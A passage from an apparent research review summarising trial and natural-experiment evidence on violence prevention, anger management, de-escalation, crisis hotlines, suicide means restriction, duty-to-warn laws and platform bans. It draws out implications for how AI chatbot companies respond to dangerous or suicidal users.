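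In the earlier trial, participants had 45% fewer arrests for violent crime in police records than comparable boys in the control group. In the second year of the later trial, the difference was 50%. These effects are large for a weekly hour of group work, and their appearance in both trials is reassuring. But the reduction in arrests in the earlier trial did not persist after the programme ended, and the researchers had no arrest data from after the later programme ended. Graduation rates in the earlier trial, however, rose by 12% to 19%, depending on the measure.

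To see what the boys had learned, the researchers led about half of those in the later trial to believe that a classmate had provoked them, then gave them a chance to retaliate. Boys from the programme took 80% longer to decide, but retaliated about as much as the others. If the programme works by slowing boys' decisions, a developer who scored a chatbot only on whether angry users sounded more forgiving by the end of a chat could miss a useful effect.

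Heller and colleagues also studied 2,693 male admissions to Chicago's juvenile detention centre, where staff ran similar group sessions twice a day in some units and not in others. Random assignment made some boys more likely than others to enter the units with sessions. Those who received the programme were 21% less likely to return within 18 months. The units with sessions also rewarded good behaviour and required better-educated staff, so the sessions may not explain the whole reduction.

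The approach has not shown a clear benefit in every trial. *A Systematic Review of Non-pharmacological Strategies to Reduce the Risk of Violence* describes a randomised trial by Cullen and colleagues of a cognitive behavioural programme for forensic psychiatric patients with psychotic disorders. More than half of the 44 patients who began the programme did not complete its 30 sessions. Violence did not fall significantly, either by the end of treatment or a year later, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

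### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The longest follow-up is *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023), a study of 999 men involved in crime and violence whom a local nonprofit recruited in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. One lottery assigned eight weeks of group therapy and another assigned a $200 cash grant, creating four groups that received therapy, cash, both or neither.

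The men met for therapy in groups of 20, three times a week for three or four hours. Between meetings, each group's two facilitators visited the men at home or at work. Most facilitators had been criminals or members of armed groups. The facilitators taught the men to manage anger, plan ahead and think of themselves as ordinary members of society, and set homework that grew harder over time.

Blattman and colleagues combined drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying weapons, arrests, hostile attitudes and domestic abuse into one index. The table gives each group's difference from the men who received neither therapy nor cash, in standard deviations. A negative number means less antisocial behaviour.

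| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 (p = .005) | −0.08 (p = .36) | −0.20 (p = .059) |
| Cash only | −0.08 (p = .39) | +0.13 (p = .18) | −0.08 (p = .48) |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 (p = .001) | −0.25 (p = .005) | −0.25 (p = .019) |

In the ten-year survey, the men in both therapy groups reported about one theft or robbery fewer every two weeks than the control group, a reduction of roughly half. The researchers had earlier asked scholars who had cited the previous results to predict the outcome, and almost all of the 30 who replied expected therapy alone to have no remaining effect. The benefit was concentrated in the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start, and the other three quarters showed almost none. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the most alarming users may be the ones who would benefit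 most if an assistant engaged with them.

Neither therapy group differed significantly from the control group in abuse of partners, and neither had fewer deaths. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died. About a quarter of these deaths were violent, and most of those were mob killings of suspected thieves.

All the data on crime came from the men's own accounts, because Liberia has no usable police records. After a year, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know a sample of the men and then judged whether each had stolen, gambled, used marijuana or been homeless. Their judgements matched the men's survey answers about 80% of the time, and there was no significant sign that men who had received therapy hid more of this behaviour in the survey than the others.

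Members of the control group, who received neither therapy nor cash, reported 5.7 thefts and robberies per fortnight at the start and 1.8 a year later. Most evaluations of deradicalisation programmes have no control group, so they cannot measure how much people improve without help.

### Therapy and a job in Chicago

READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) tried a similar combination with men at extreme risk of shooting someone or being shot. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men to an offer of READI or to a control group. Within 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group.

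UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) describes a programme that offered men an 18-month subsidised job, paid group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a safe place to spend the day, and referrals for legal, mental health and drug problems. Of the men who received an offer, 55% attended at least one day. Those who stayed active worked three quarters of the weeks available to them while the programme met in person, which is impressive for a group with an average of 17 previous arrests.

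READI made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main outcome, which combined being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men, but after adjustment for testing three outcomes, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance (p = .13). They also had 11% more arrests for other serious violent crimes, but this difference was not significant either. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* that READI reduced arrests for shootings and homicides, a stronger claim than the trial supports.

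The benefit was clearest among men referred by community outreach workers rather than by prison staff or a risk-prediction algorithm. In that group, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%, and both results held after the statistical adjustment. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) report that staff often described passing over high-risk men who did not seem ready to change. The men referred by outreach workers also appear to have received more of the programme. Whatever explains this result, people who knew the neighbourhood had chosen these men, and no one chooses an AI assistant's users in this way.

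### Calming an angry person

All of these programmes took weeks or months. De-escalation has to work within minutes, and the best-known trial of it involved police officers in Louisville, Kentucky. Researchers could not simply randomise individual officers, because trained and untrained officers work together. The lead researcher explains in an interview with the Police Executive Research Forum, which developed the training, that they randomised the order in which divisions took the course and compared trained divisions with those still waiting. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training* lists nine divisions and a study period of January 2018 to April 2020.

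After training, incidents in which officers used force fell by 28.1%, injuries to citizens by 26.3% and injuries to officers by 36%, according to a summary by NCJA, a US criminal justice association. A shortened eight-hour version of the course produced similar results in Indianapolis. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025), which covers 1,563 officers there, reports that the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%. Officers' attitudes improved immediately after the course, but many of the gains faded.

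These results are encouraging for policing, but they measure what officers did. An officer who steps back and waits will use less force even if the other person stays just as angry. A chatbot can't use force, so much of this benefit doesn't apply to a chat. Some of the technique is also physical. Arnold Ventures' *They Fought Smarter, Not Harder* quotes advice to keep a distance and use a low tone. It also quotes advice to treat the person like a human being, and a warning that a commanding voice and shouted orders will not work with someone in a mental health crisis. A chatbot could follow this second part, but the police trials can't show how much it contributes.

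Health care has less evidence, even though its staff often face aggression. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has looked for trials of de-escalation several times. *De-escalation techniques for psychosis-induced aggression or agitation* (Du et al., 2017) found none it could include. *De-escalation techniques for managing non-psychosis induced aggression in adults* (Spencer et al., 2018) found one, with 306 people with dementia in French nursing homes, but it had not measured the outcomes the reviewers were looking for. Geoffrion and colleagues (2020) reviewed nine studies of training for health workers and concluded that it may improve knowledge and attitudes without reducing the aggression they face. Hospitals widely teach de-escalation because it is sensible and the alternatives include restraint, but trials have not shown that it works.

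Experiments have given little support to the old idea that people need to let anger out, so simply letting an angry user talk may not be enough. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) had 600 students write an essay and then receive an insulting assessment of it. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some did not hit anything. The first group was the angriest afterwards and gave their supposed critic the harshest blasts of noise in a later game. The students who had not hit anything were the least aggressive.

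*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by about 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that increase arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had almost no effect on average (0.02), although results varied between activities. The calming exercises worked whether people received them from a therapist, a researcher or a digital platform, so this is one of the few findings here that may transfer easily to software.

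These studies tested hitting a bag, not talking, so they don't show that conversation makes anger worse. They do give some support to the worry about rehearsal, because the students who kept thinking about the person who had insulted them fared worst. An assistant that keeps asking a furious user to describe what an ex-partner did could prolong the anger while appearing to listen well. The Chicago counsellors let boys talk about their week, but they also taught deep breathing and asked what else a confrontation might have meant.

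### Treating an urge by text

The trial whose treatment most resembled an online chat was for people who view child sexual abuse material. In *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse material*, Lätth and colleagues (2022) recruited 160 of them, largely through dark web forums. Half received Prevent It, an eight-week course of written therapy with support from a therapist, and half received a placebo programme. The Prevent It group reported a larger fall in weekly time spent viewing the material than the placebo group.

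The result relies on anonymous self-reports, and people who volunteer for treatment already want to change. The effect was also small, and the trial followed participants for only a month after treatment. Still, it shows that some people will disclose an urge to offend and work on it entirely in writing, without being paid, attending in person or giving their names. Anonymity probably helped to recruit them. It also meant that the therapists could not report anyone, whereas an AI company with users' account details would have to decide whether to do so.

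Written support for young people at risk of violence is less developed. *Adapting a digital intervention to prevent youth violence and depressive symptoms* describes iDOVE, which combines a brief therapy session in a hospital emergency department with text messages. Researchers are adapting it for two community groups in Indianapolis. As in Prevent It, humans are involved in providing the help.

### Money, mentors and physical presence

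The programmes with the best results gave people repeated practice in handling situations from their own lives. An assistant could offer some of this practice, for example by role-playing a conversation about an unpaid debt or asking what else an insult might mean. It could not pay the user, introduce a mentor or visit in person, so it may not match the programmes' results if they depended heavily on those things.

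The Liberia study provides the best evidence on whether money helps, because it tested cash and therapy separately. Cash alone had no lasting effect on antisocial behaviour. The effects of therapy alone had faded after a year, but the effects of therapy with cash had not, even though most of the small businesses the men started with their grants had failed by then. Blattman and colleagues think the money let the men eat, dress decently and practise their new habits for a few months without stealing. But after ten years the difference between therapy alone and therapy with cash was small enough to be due to chance, so the money may have helped without being essential.

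READI can't separate the effect of the job from that of the therapy, because no group received only one of them. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier research in which jobs alone did not reduce violence, and infer that the therapy may have been critical. The combination costs $23,000 per participant per year, according to Results for America's *READI Chicago*. Therapy, cash and administration in Liberia cost $530 per man, and Becoming a Man cost less than $2,000 per boy.

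The evidence on mentors is less clear. Heller and colleagues' survey data showed no sign that a general mentoring effect explained their results, but fewer than half of the boys had responded. The programme's later history suggests that the counsellor matters. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021) report in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact* that Becoming a Man's average effect seemed to shrink as the programme spread through Chicago, until they could no longer distinguish it from zero, though they could not rule out that the effect had stayed constant. One of their explanations is that good counsellors are scarce and the programme did not raise wages to attract more.

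Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues also found that Youth Guidance's own measures of how well counsellors delivered the programme barely agreed with one another. A chatbot doesn't depend on hiring enough staff, but if the people who run the programme can't say precisely what a good counsellor does, a developer will struggle to train a model to do it.

Physical presence is the hardest of the three to replace, and no trial has isolated its effect. The Liberian facilitators went to find the men on the days between sessions, and often had similar backgrounds. In Chicago, many men agreed to join READI only after outreach workers had approached them several times, and men that reluctant may never open an app.

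## Natural experiments: opening hotlines, removing means, requiring reports and banning users

When a government opens a hotline or bans a dangerous product, it affects millions of people at once, enough for researchers to study the effect on deaths. Four kinds of change resemble choices an AI company can make: offering people a conversation, withholding the means of harm, reporting people who make threats, and banning users.

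### Opening a hotline

In July 2022 the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national suicide line with 988, and it put more than $1.5 billion into crisis centres. Patel, Liu and Jena estimated the effect on young people in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they fitted a statistical model to suicide deaths from 1999 up to the launch and extended its trend and seasonal pattern to December 2024. The model predicted 39,901 suicides at ages 15 to 34 (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer.

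The projection is the weak point. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that about 11 young people per 100,000 died by suicide in 2010 and nearly 18 per 100,000 in 2022. If that rise was about to end anyway, the model would count the difference as lives saved. But the rate dropped to about 15 rather than just leveling off, and the result held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the model. The article also reports that the effect looked slight across all ages and became clear only when the researchers split the data by age. Young people use the line most, which is a good reason to look at them separately, but a pattern found by dividing up the data needs confirmation.

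The researchers also checked cancer deaths, which did not change, so a general fault in the mortality data is unlikely. England, which launched no comparable line, had no similar fall in youth suicide. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below the projection. We would expect this smaller fall if 988 worked, but something else could also have been reducing suicide at every age. If that other factor lowered suicides among young people by 4.5% too, 988 would account for about 6.5 of the 11 percentage points.

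The comparison between states doesn't suggest that lives saved rose steadily with calls answered. Youth suicides were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where they rose least (by 24%). The national figure was 11.0%, only slightly better than in the low-uptake states. Since the high-uptake states hold about a sixth of the population, the 30 states in between must have averaged a fall of 9% or 10%, slightly less than the low-uptake states. This arithmetic is rough, because the researchers modelled the states and the nation separately. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, adds that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

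Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, compared the states in another way and reached a less hopeful result. Before the launch, crisis centres in some states missed many of the calls routed to them. If answering more calls saved lives, suicides should have fallen further in those states than in others, because their centres had more room to improve. The centres did answer many more calls, but the researchers detected no corresponding fall in suicides, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run fall.

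Both results could be right. Hansen and colleagues compared states with one another, so their study would miss any benefit that reached every state equally, such as a phone number that is easy to remember. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the system redirects missed calls to a national backup centre, whose counsellors can respond but may know less about local services. Hansen and colleagues were therefore partly testing whether a local counsellor does better than a distant one. Patel's team tested the launch as a whole, but with a weaker comparison.

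In 2017 the rapper Logic had a hit with a song about a man who calls the Lifeline and recovers; its title was the Lifeline's old number. *Association of Logic's hip hop song* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) compared the 34 days when the song drew most attention on Twitter with a forecast from earlier years. The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%). The fall in suicides was not statistically significant for any one of the three bursts of attention that made up the 34 days, and the combined fall lost significance when the researchers added two smaller bursts.

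If the extra calls explained the whole fall in deaths, about one call in 40 would have prevented a death within weeks. That rate is hard to believe, even for people who ring a crisis line. Some of the fall may be due to chance, and some may have come from people who heard a story of recovery and never rang anyone.

Older British evidence shows that comparisons between places can mislead. An early study credited branches of the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, with lower suicide rates in the towns that had them. *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?* (Jennings, Barraclough and Moss, 1978) used four better methods of matching towns with and without branches and found no significant difference. Even a well-matched comparison could miss a benefit if volunteers tended to open branches where suicide was becoming more common.

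An easily reached hotline may well prevent deaths among young people, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. This matters to AI companies partly because many people will never call one. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as somewhere they might turn for support.

### Removing the means

The evidence for restricting access to lethal means is stronger. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarises 20 reviews covering 179 studies. Most of the studies compare deaths before and after a change, or compare an area that made the change with one that didn't. The paper rates the quality of 12 of the reviews "critically low", though often because the reviewers hadn't registered a protocol in advance, which few researchers did when the older reviews appeared.

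The largest effects come from physical barriers at places where many people had died. In one pooled estimate, deaths at those sites were 91% lower after barriers were built (rate ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). Authorities tend to build barriers after a run of deaths, so some of the decrease might have happened anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain one that large. It is less clear whether people go elsewhere. One review found an 86% decrease at the protected sites and a 44% increase at sites nearby, which still left fewer deaths overall. Another found no significant increase elsewhere, but its confidence interval ranged from a 16% decrease to more than a doubling.

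How much people switch to other means also varies with what is removed. In the better studies of bans on certain hazardous products, deaths involving those products fell by 28% to 61%, and deaths by all means fell by 7% to 45%. When 13 countries made a common household hazard less deadly, deaths from it fell in all of them, but deaths by other means rose in eight.

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* cites 62 evaluations of policies that restricted one class of means. The median fall in deaths by that class was 1.18 per 100,000 people, while the median fall in all suicides was only 0.09. These figures don't reliably show whether people switched to other means. The middle half of the results for all suicides ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65, and a recession can move a country's suicide rate by more than any of these policies would. The article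 describes little evidence of substitution, but a sceptic could read the same numbers as showing that nearly everyone switched.

Economists who model the value of these measures have had to assume how much substitution would occur. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* describes one model that assumed none, one that assumed a little and one that assumed everyone would switch. It also raises the possibility of substitution over time, where someone survives this month but dies by suicide later because nobody treated the underlying problem. Few of the studies could detect this because they counted deaths in a population and did not follow individuals.

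### Information available elsewhere

An assistant that refuses to describe a method removes nothing from the user's surroundings, and the user may find the same facts in a book or through a search engine. A best-selling suicide manual, published in the United States in 1991, is a closer parallel. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after it appeared. Deaths by one of the methods it recommended rose substantially in the following year, but deaths by other methods and total suicides did not change significantly.

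A national follow-up in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) had a similar result. From 1990 to 1991, deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, and deaths by another from 3,143 to 3,314, while total suicides did not change. The researchers concluded that the figures suggest but do not prove that the manual influenced people's choice of method.

The data can't establish that instructions change how people die but not how many do. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, in a country that then had about 30,000 suicides a year. Chance alone could easily move the annual total by a couple of hundred, so the effect might not have been visible in the national total even if all 274 people would otherwise have lived. The study also compared only two years and had no control group, so any other influence on the choice of method in 1991 would look like an effect of the manual.

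Other evidence suggests that a newly popular method can add to the number of deaths. In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) examined three periods in which a new method spread quickly, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Overall suicide rates rose by 23% to 71% in five of the six groups they studied (men and women in each period), but fell by 46% among women in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992. In Taiwan, the overall rate had already been rising for about seven years before the new method appeared, and a recession may have contributed. To calculate how many lives were lost to the new methods, they assumed that 30% of the deaths would not otherwise have happened, a figure they took from an earlier case in which a means had become less available.

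The effect of reporting on a suicide method may depend heavily on how familiar the method already is. In the early years of the Taiwanese epidemic, according to *The Impact of Media Reporting*, each newspaper report of a death by the new method was associated with a 16% increase in such deaths the next day. Newspapers later reported fewer of these deaths, but the number of deaths stayed high. The researchers suggest that further reports may make little difference once a method is well known.

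So "they could find it anyway" is a reasonable argument only about facts that everybody knows. Even when the material is available, a user with a search engine still has to find, compare and understand it, whereas an assistant could do all of that, fit the answer to the user's circumstances and settle their doubts. Small obstacles seem to deter some people. Steeg and colleagues describe six studies of limits on how much of a common product a shop could sell at once. In five of them, related hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% after the limits were introduced, even though buyers could visit a second shop. The effect on deaths was mixed. For more hazardous products, bans worked better than licensing, and the only sufficiently large study of rules that reduced access without a ban found no fall in self-harm.

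A refusal by one assistant is more like the sales limit than the ban, so its direct effect on deaths is probably small. Refusing may still be worthwhile, because it does an ambivalent user no harm if the assistant keeps talking to them, and the worst of a crisis may pass during an hour's delay. None of these studies followed people who had asked for instructions and been refused, and none examined attacks on others. People planning such attacks may be more or less likely than suicidal people to find another way.

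### Requiring therapists to warn

Since California's Tarasoff judgment in the 1970s, many US states have required therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. A warning might save the intended victim, but patients might stop confiding in therapists or stay away altogether. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%* (Behar, 2010), a blog post hostile to the duty, reproduces a summary in which the economist Griffin Edwards suggests that therapists may also avoid the most dangerous patients because of the legal risk.

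Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, studied states that adopted different rules at different times. Some require a warning, some only permit one, and some have no rule. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each state's homicide rate with that state's own average, so that lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont do not distort the result. If homicide rises in states that adopt a mandatory duty, relative to states that have not changed their rules, this method treats the rise as an effect of the law. Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also tests killings by people who knew the victim, which is sensible because patients' threats are often about someone they know.

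Edwards concluded that mandatory laws increase homicide. The 9% in Behar's title comes from a January 2010 draft, four years before the article appeared in a journal, so it is at best a rough guide to the size of the effect.

There is good reason to doubt that the laws caused a rise that large. If a mandatory law raised homicide by 9%, then about one in twelve killings in those states happened because a patient kept quiet or stayed away from therapy, or because a therapist turned someone away. Half that effect would still mean about one in 23. Either would be a remarkably large share for a rule that applies only to conversations with therapists, since most violent people are not in therapy.

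The timing of the laws is another difficulty. A state may adopt a duty to warn because of a notorious killing or a rise in violence, and a fixed-effects model doesn't correct for this, since it removes only differences between states that stay constant. American homicide also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, more in some states than in others, so a law that took effect just before a local surge would appear to have caused it. A fall in treatment among potentially violent patients after a law took effect would be more direct evidence, but homicide statistics don't show who was seeing a therapist.

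The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about automatic reporting, but little more. It isn't evidence against warning a particular person who is in danger, because a warning can save that person even if the rule requiring it deters others from talking.

An AI company that reports users could deter disclosure in the same way, even if it reports few of them, because people can fear outcomes that rarely happen. Scientific American mentions a survey in which many respondents worried that calling 988 would lead to forced hospitalisation, although a 2024 white paper found that involuntary rescues are rare. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals to law enforcement in a quarter are few compared with its user base, but news stories about arrests may influence far more people. The harm depends on what users lose by staying silent. Patients who avoid therapists lose treatment, but nobody has yet measured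 how telling a chatbot about a plan affects the number of deaths or attacks.

### Banning users

Most research on exclusion concerns social media and usually compares what people posted before and after a ban. In 2017 Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared members of two forums that Reddit had closed, one for mocking fat people and one for racism, with members of similar forums that had stayed open. More members of the closed forums stopped using Reddit than expected, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. This is good evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but it can't show what happened to the people who left, who may have been the most committed.

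Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied that question in 2021 by following two other Reddit communities to websites of their own. One was for supporters of Donald Trump and the other for "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities shrank after the move, with fewer posts and newcomers. But the Trump supporters' posts became more hostile and contained more of the language that the researchers associated with radicalisation. This change doesn't by itself prove that exclusion made anyone more extreme, because committed members are more likely to follow a forum to a new address, and political events in the same months could also have affected what they wrote.

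New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found a similar migration in 2025, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*. As platforms under pressure from law enforcement moderated militancy more heavily, sympathisers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram. But people also choose Telegram for privacy or because their friends use it. To separate those reasons from the effect of moderation, researchers would need to compare the people who faced heavier moderation with similar people on a platform whose rules had not changed. Where someone posts is also a poor guide to whether they will become violent.

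The clearest benefit of these bans, a smaller audience, hardly applies to a private chat. Banning a chatbot user can still cut off operational help and stop the model from validating a plan. How long that lasts depends on how easily the user can open another account, switch to a competitor or download a model that no company monitors. The risk that a ban hardens users may also differ, because a chatbot user leaves alone, while members of a banned forum can move together and stay loyal to it.

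A ban also prevents the company from seeing whether a user's vague threat has become a plan with a date and place. Elliot Taylor, the founder of ThroughLine, which AI companies hire to connect users with helplines, told Reuters that when an AI shuts down a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still have no support. Taylor has a commercial interest in such referrals, but the point is fair. OpenAI banned a user without informing the authorities, and that person later carried out a deadly school shooting in Canada.

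## Programme evaluations without a control group: crisis lines, deradicalisation and help for people who fear offending

Crisis lines, exit programmes for extremists and clinics for people who fear they will abuse a child keep talking to people whom an AI company might ban. Their staff have long experience of these conversations, but evaluators have rarely compared the services' clients with similar people who got no help. When they have, the comparison group has usually been small or poorly matched.

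### What callers report

In 2003 and 2004, counsellors at eight American crisis centres questioned callers near the start of a call and again at the end. By the end, suicidal callers were on average less intent on dying, less hopeless and in less psychological pain. Interviewers later reached 380 of the 1,085 suicidal callers, usually within three weeks. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports that 43.2% of them had had suicidal thoughts since the call, 7.4% had made plans and 2.9% had attempted suicide. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), by the same team, found that a caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality. That is a good reason for a helper, whether human or AI, to ask about intent again before a conversation ends.

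The callers missing from these figures were probably in more danger than those included. Counsellors assessed only 52.3% of eligible callers. Of those not assessed, 26.5% (roughly 650 people) were left out because their suicide risk was too high. The suicidal callers whom interviewers reached later had also been at lower risk than the 705 they did not reach. If those 705 attempted suicide at twice the rate of the callers who were reached, the overall rate would be nearly 5% instead of 2.9%.

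A Chinese hotline lost far fewer people to follow-up but had the same problem. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 2,000 young callers for a year and lost touch with 344, who were more likely than the rest to have started the call with high suicide intent. An AI company that surveyed its users after a crisis would also hear least from those who had stopped using the app.

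The American team found some suicidal callers by accident, among another 1,617 callers whom counsellors had classed as being in crisis but not suicidal. Interviewers reached 801 of them, and 94 said they had had suicidal thoughts since the call. Fifty-two of those 94 had already felt suicidal when they rang, and 17 of the 52 had not told the counsellor. Kalafat and colleagues concluded that counsellors should assess suicide risk on every crisis call.

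The most quoted recent figures come from Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average 13 days after the call. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since the call.

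The 88.1% does not measure the share of callers whose lives the line saved. By their own account, 111 of the callers had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they rang. Only about 50 interviewees did not credit the call with stopping them. Even if all of them were among those 111, more than 50 people must have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call stopped them. They may have meant that it kept things from getting worse, or simply have been grateful.

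The sample also favoured calls that had gone well. Counsellors invited callers only at the end of a call, which excluded anyone who had hung up in anger, and they did not invite callers who needed emergency services. The survey method may also affect the answers. In an earlier study, 66.8% of suicidal users told an automated survey after an online chat that the chat had helped. Typed conversations may help less than spoken ones, but people may also be franker with a form than with an interviewer.

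Gould and colleagues also asked callers what the counsellor had done. Callers who felt the counsellor had connected with them, worked with them on their problems and attended to their safety reported better outcomes, including fewer suicidal thoughts since the call. Among callers who had made a plan for future crises, 73.4% said the call had done "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of the others. A referral for mental health care was not clearly linked to any outcome.

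These links are weaker evidence than they look, because the same person rated both the counsellor and the result. Someone who feels better two weeks later may remember the counsellor more kindly. Counsellors may also have given referrals to the callers with the worst problems, which would hide any benefit of the referrals. Still, the data don't support treating a phone number as the most important part of a reply. In the earlier study, only 34 of the 151 suicidal callers who received a new referral for mental health care had been to an appointment by the time of the interview.

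Callers would often have improved without help, because of what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a man's distress is usually around 5 out of 10 and he calls only when it reaches 9. Two weeks later it will probably be closer to 5, whether or not anyone answered the phone.

Regression to the mean explains less of a change within a single call, although panic can pass in half an hour and some callers will say they feel better to be polite. The randomised trial of ASIST training is more convincing because callers did better by the end of the call when their counsellor had taken the course.

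### What monitors heard

Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle's team listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 American centres, and *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) reports that quality varied greatly from centre to centre. Hoffberg and colleagues report that, in the same study, helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% of calls fell below a minimum standard, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

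*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, reports that helpers failed to ask 46% of callers who mentioned suicidal thoughts whether they had a plan. Developers often treat crisis lines as the standard for chatbots, but a model that asked about suicide half the time would only match these helpers. Those figures are twenty years old, and better training has probably raised the human standard since. When RAND monitored ten Californian centres in 2014, staff at those belonging to the national Lifeline asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at the others.

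Mishara's team also found that callers tended to improve when helpers were empathic and respectful, made good contact and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, in which the helper mostly reflects back what the caller has said, had no significant link with outcomes. Language models are good at this kind of reflection, so the finding is awkward for developers who reward it.

An older study produced partly contrary results. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle monitored 617 calls that 110 volunteers answered at two centres. Jaycox and colleagues report that callers' depression eased more often when volunteers used a "Rogerian" style, accepting and exploring the caller's feelings and giving little direction. These volunteers also obtained more "no suicide" contracts, though such promises did worse than crisis plans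 in the trial with US soldiers.

Neither study can establish that a style caused the improvement. Being warm and collaborative is easier with a caller who is already calming down, and a helper may be directive because the caller is in greater danger. The two studies also defined their categories differently, so their findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The monitors saw much less improvement than callers report. In the older study, depressed mood eased in 14% of calls and suicidal urgency in 27%. In a later study of 1,206 calls in Quebec, urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in the rest. These figures are compatible with the 97.7% of Lifeline callers who felt helped, because a person can value a conversation and still be just as suicidal when it ends. A company that measured only user satisfaction would not find out whether its users were still suicidal.

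Experience may matter more than whether a helper is paid. In the Quebec study, suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours' experience, compared with 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers. Helpers may have improved with practice, or those who found the work hardest may have left.

Crisis lines can also send emergency services without the caller's consent. Counsellors filled in questionnaires about 491 callers in 2012 they had judged to be at imminent risk, and reported that about three quarters had cooperated in keeping themselves safe. By the counsellors' account, continuing to talk was usually compatible with protecting the caller, even at the highest level of risk.

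### When callers die more often than other people

Chan and colleagues matched older users of a Hong Kong telephone helpline to coroners' records and found higher suicide rates among users than among older people in general. The rates per 100,000 were 86.3 and 32.6 respectively for men, and 42.8 and 16.7 for women. These differences do not by themselves show that the helpline failed. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the study as the only one in their review with a low risk of bias, since few deaths would be missing from the records.

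Even with good records of deaths, the comparison isn't fair, because people use a helpline when they are already in trouble. To judge the service, we would need to know how many of the same men would have died without it, and the published figures don't show this. If their death rate would have been 120 per 100,000, the helpline prevented more than a quarter of the deaths. If it would have been 70, the helpline increased the number of deaths.

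The American interviews can be misread in a similar way. Callers who were already being treated by a mental health professional were more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts after the call (50.3% against 32.6%), most likely because their problems were more severe or longer-lasting.

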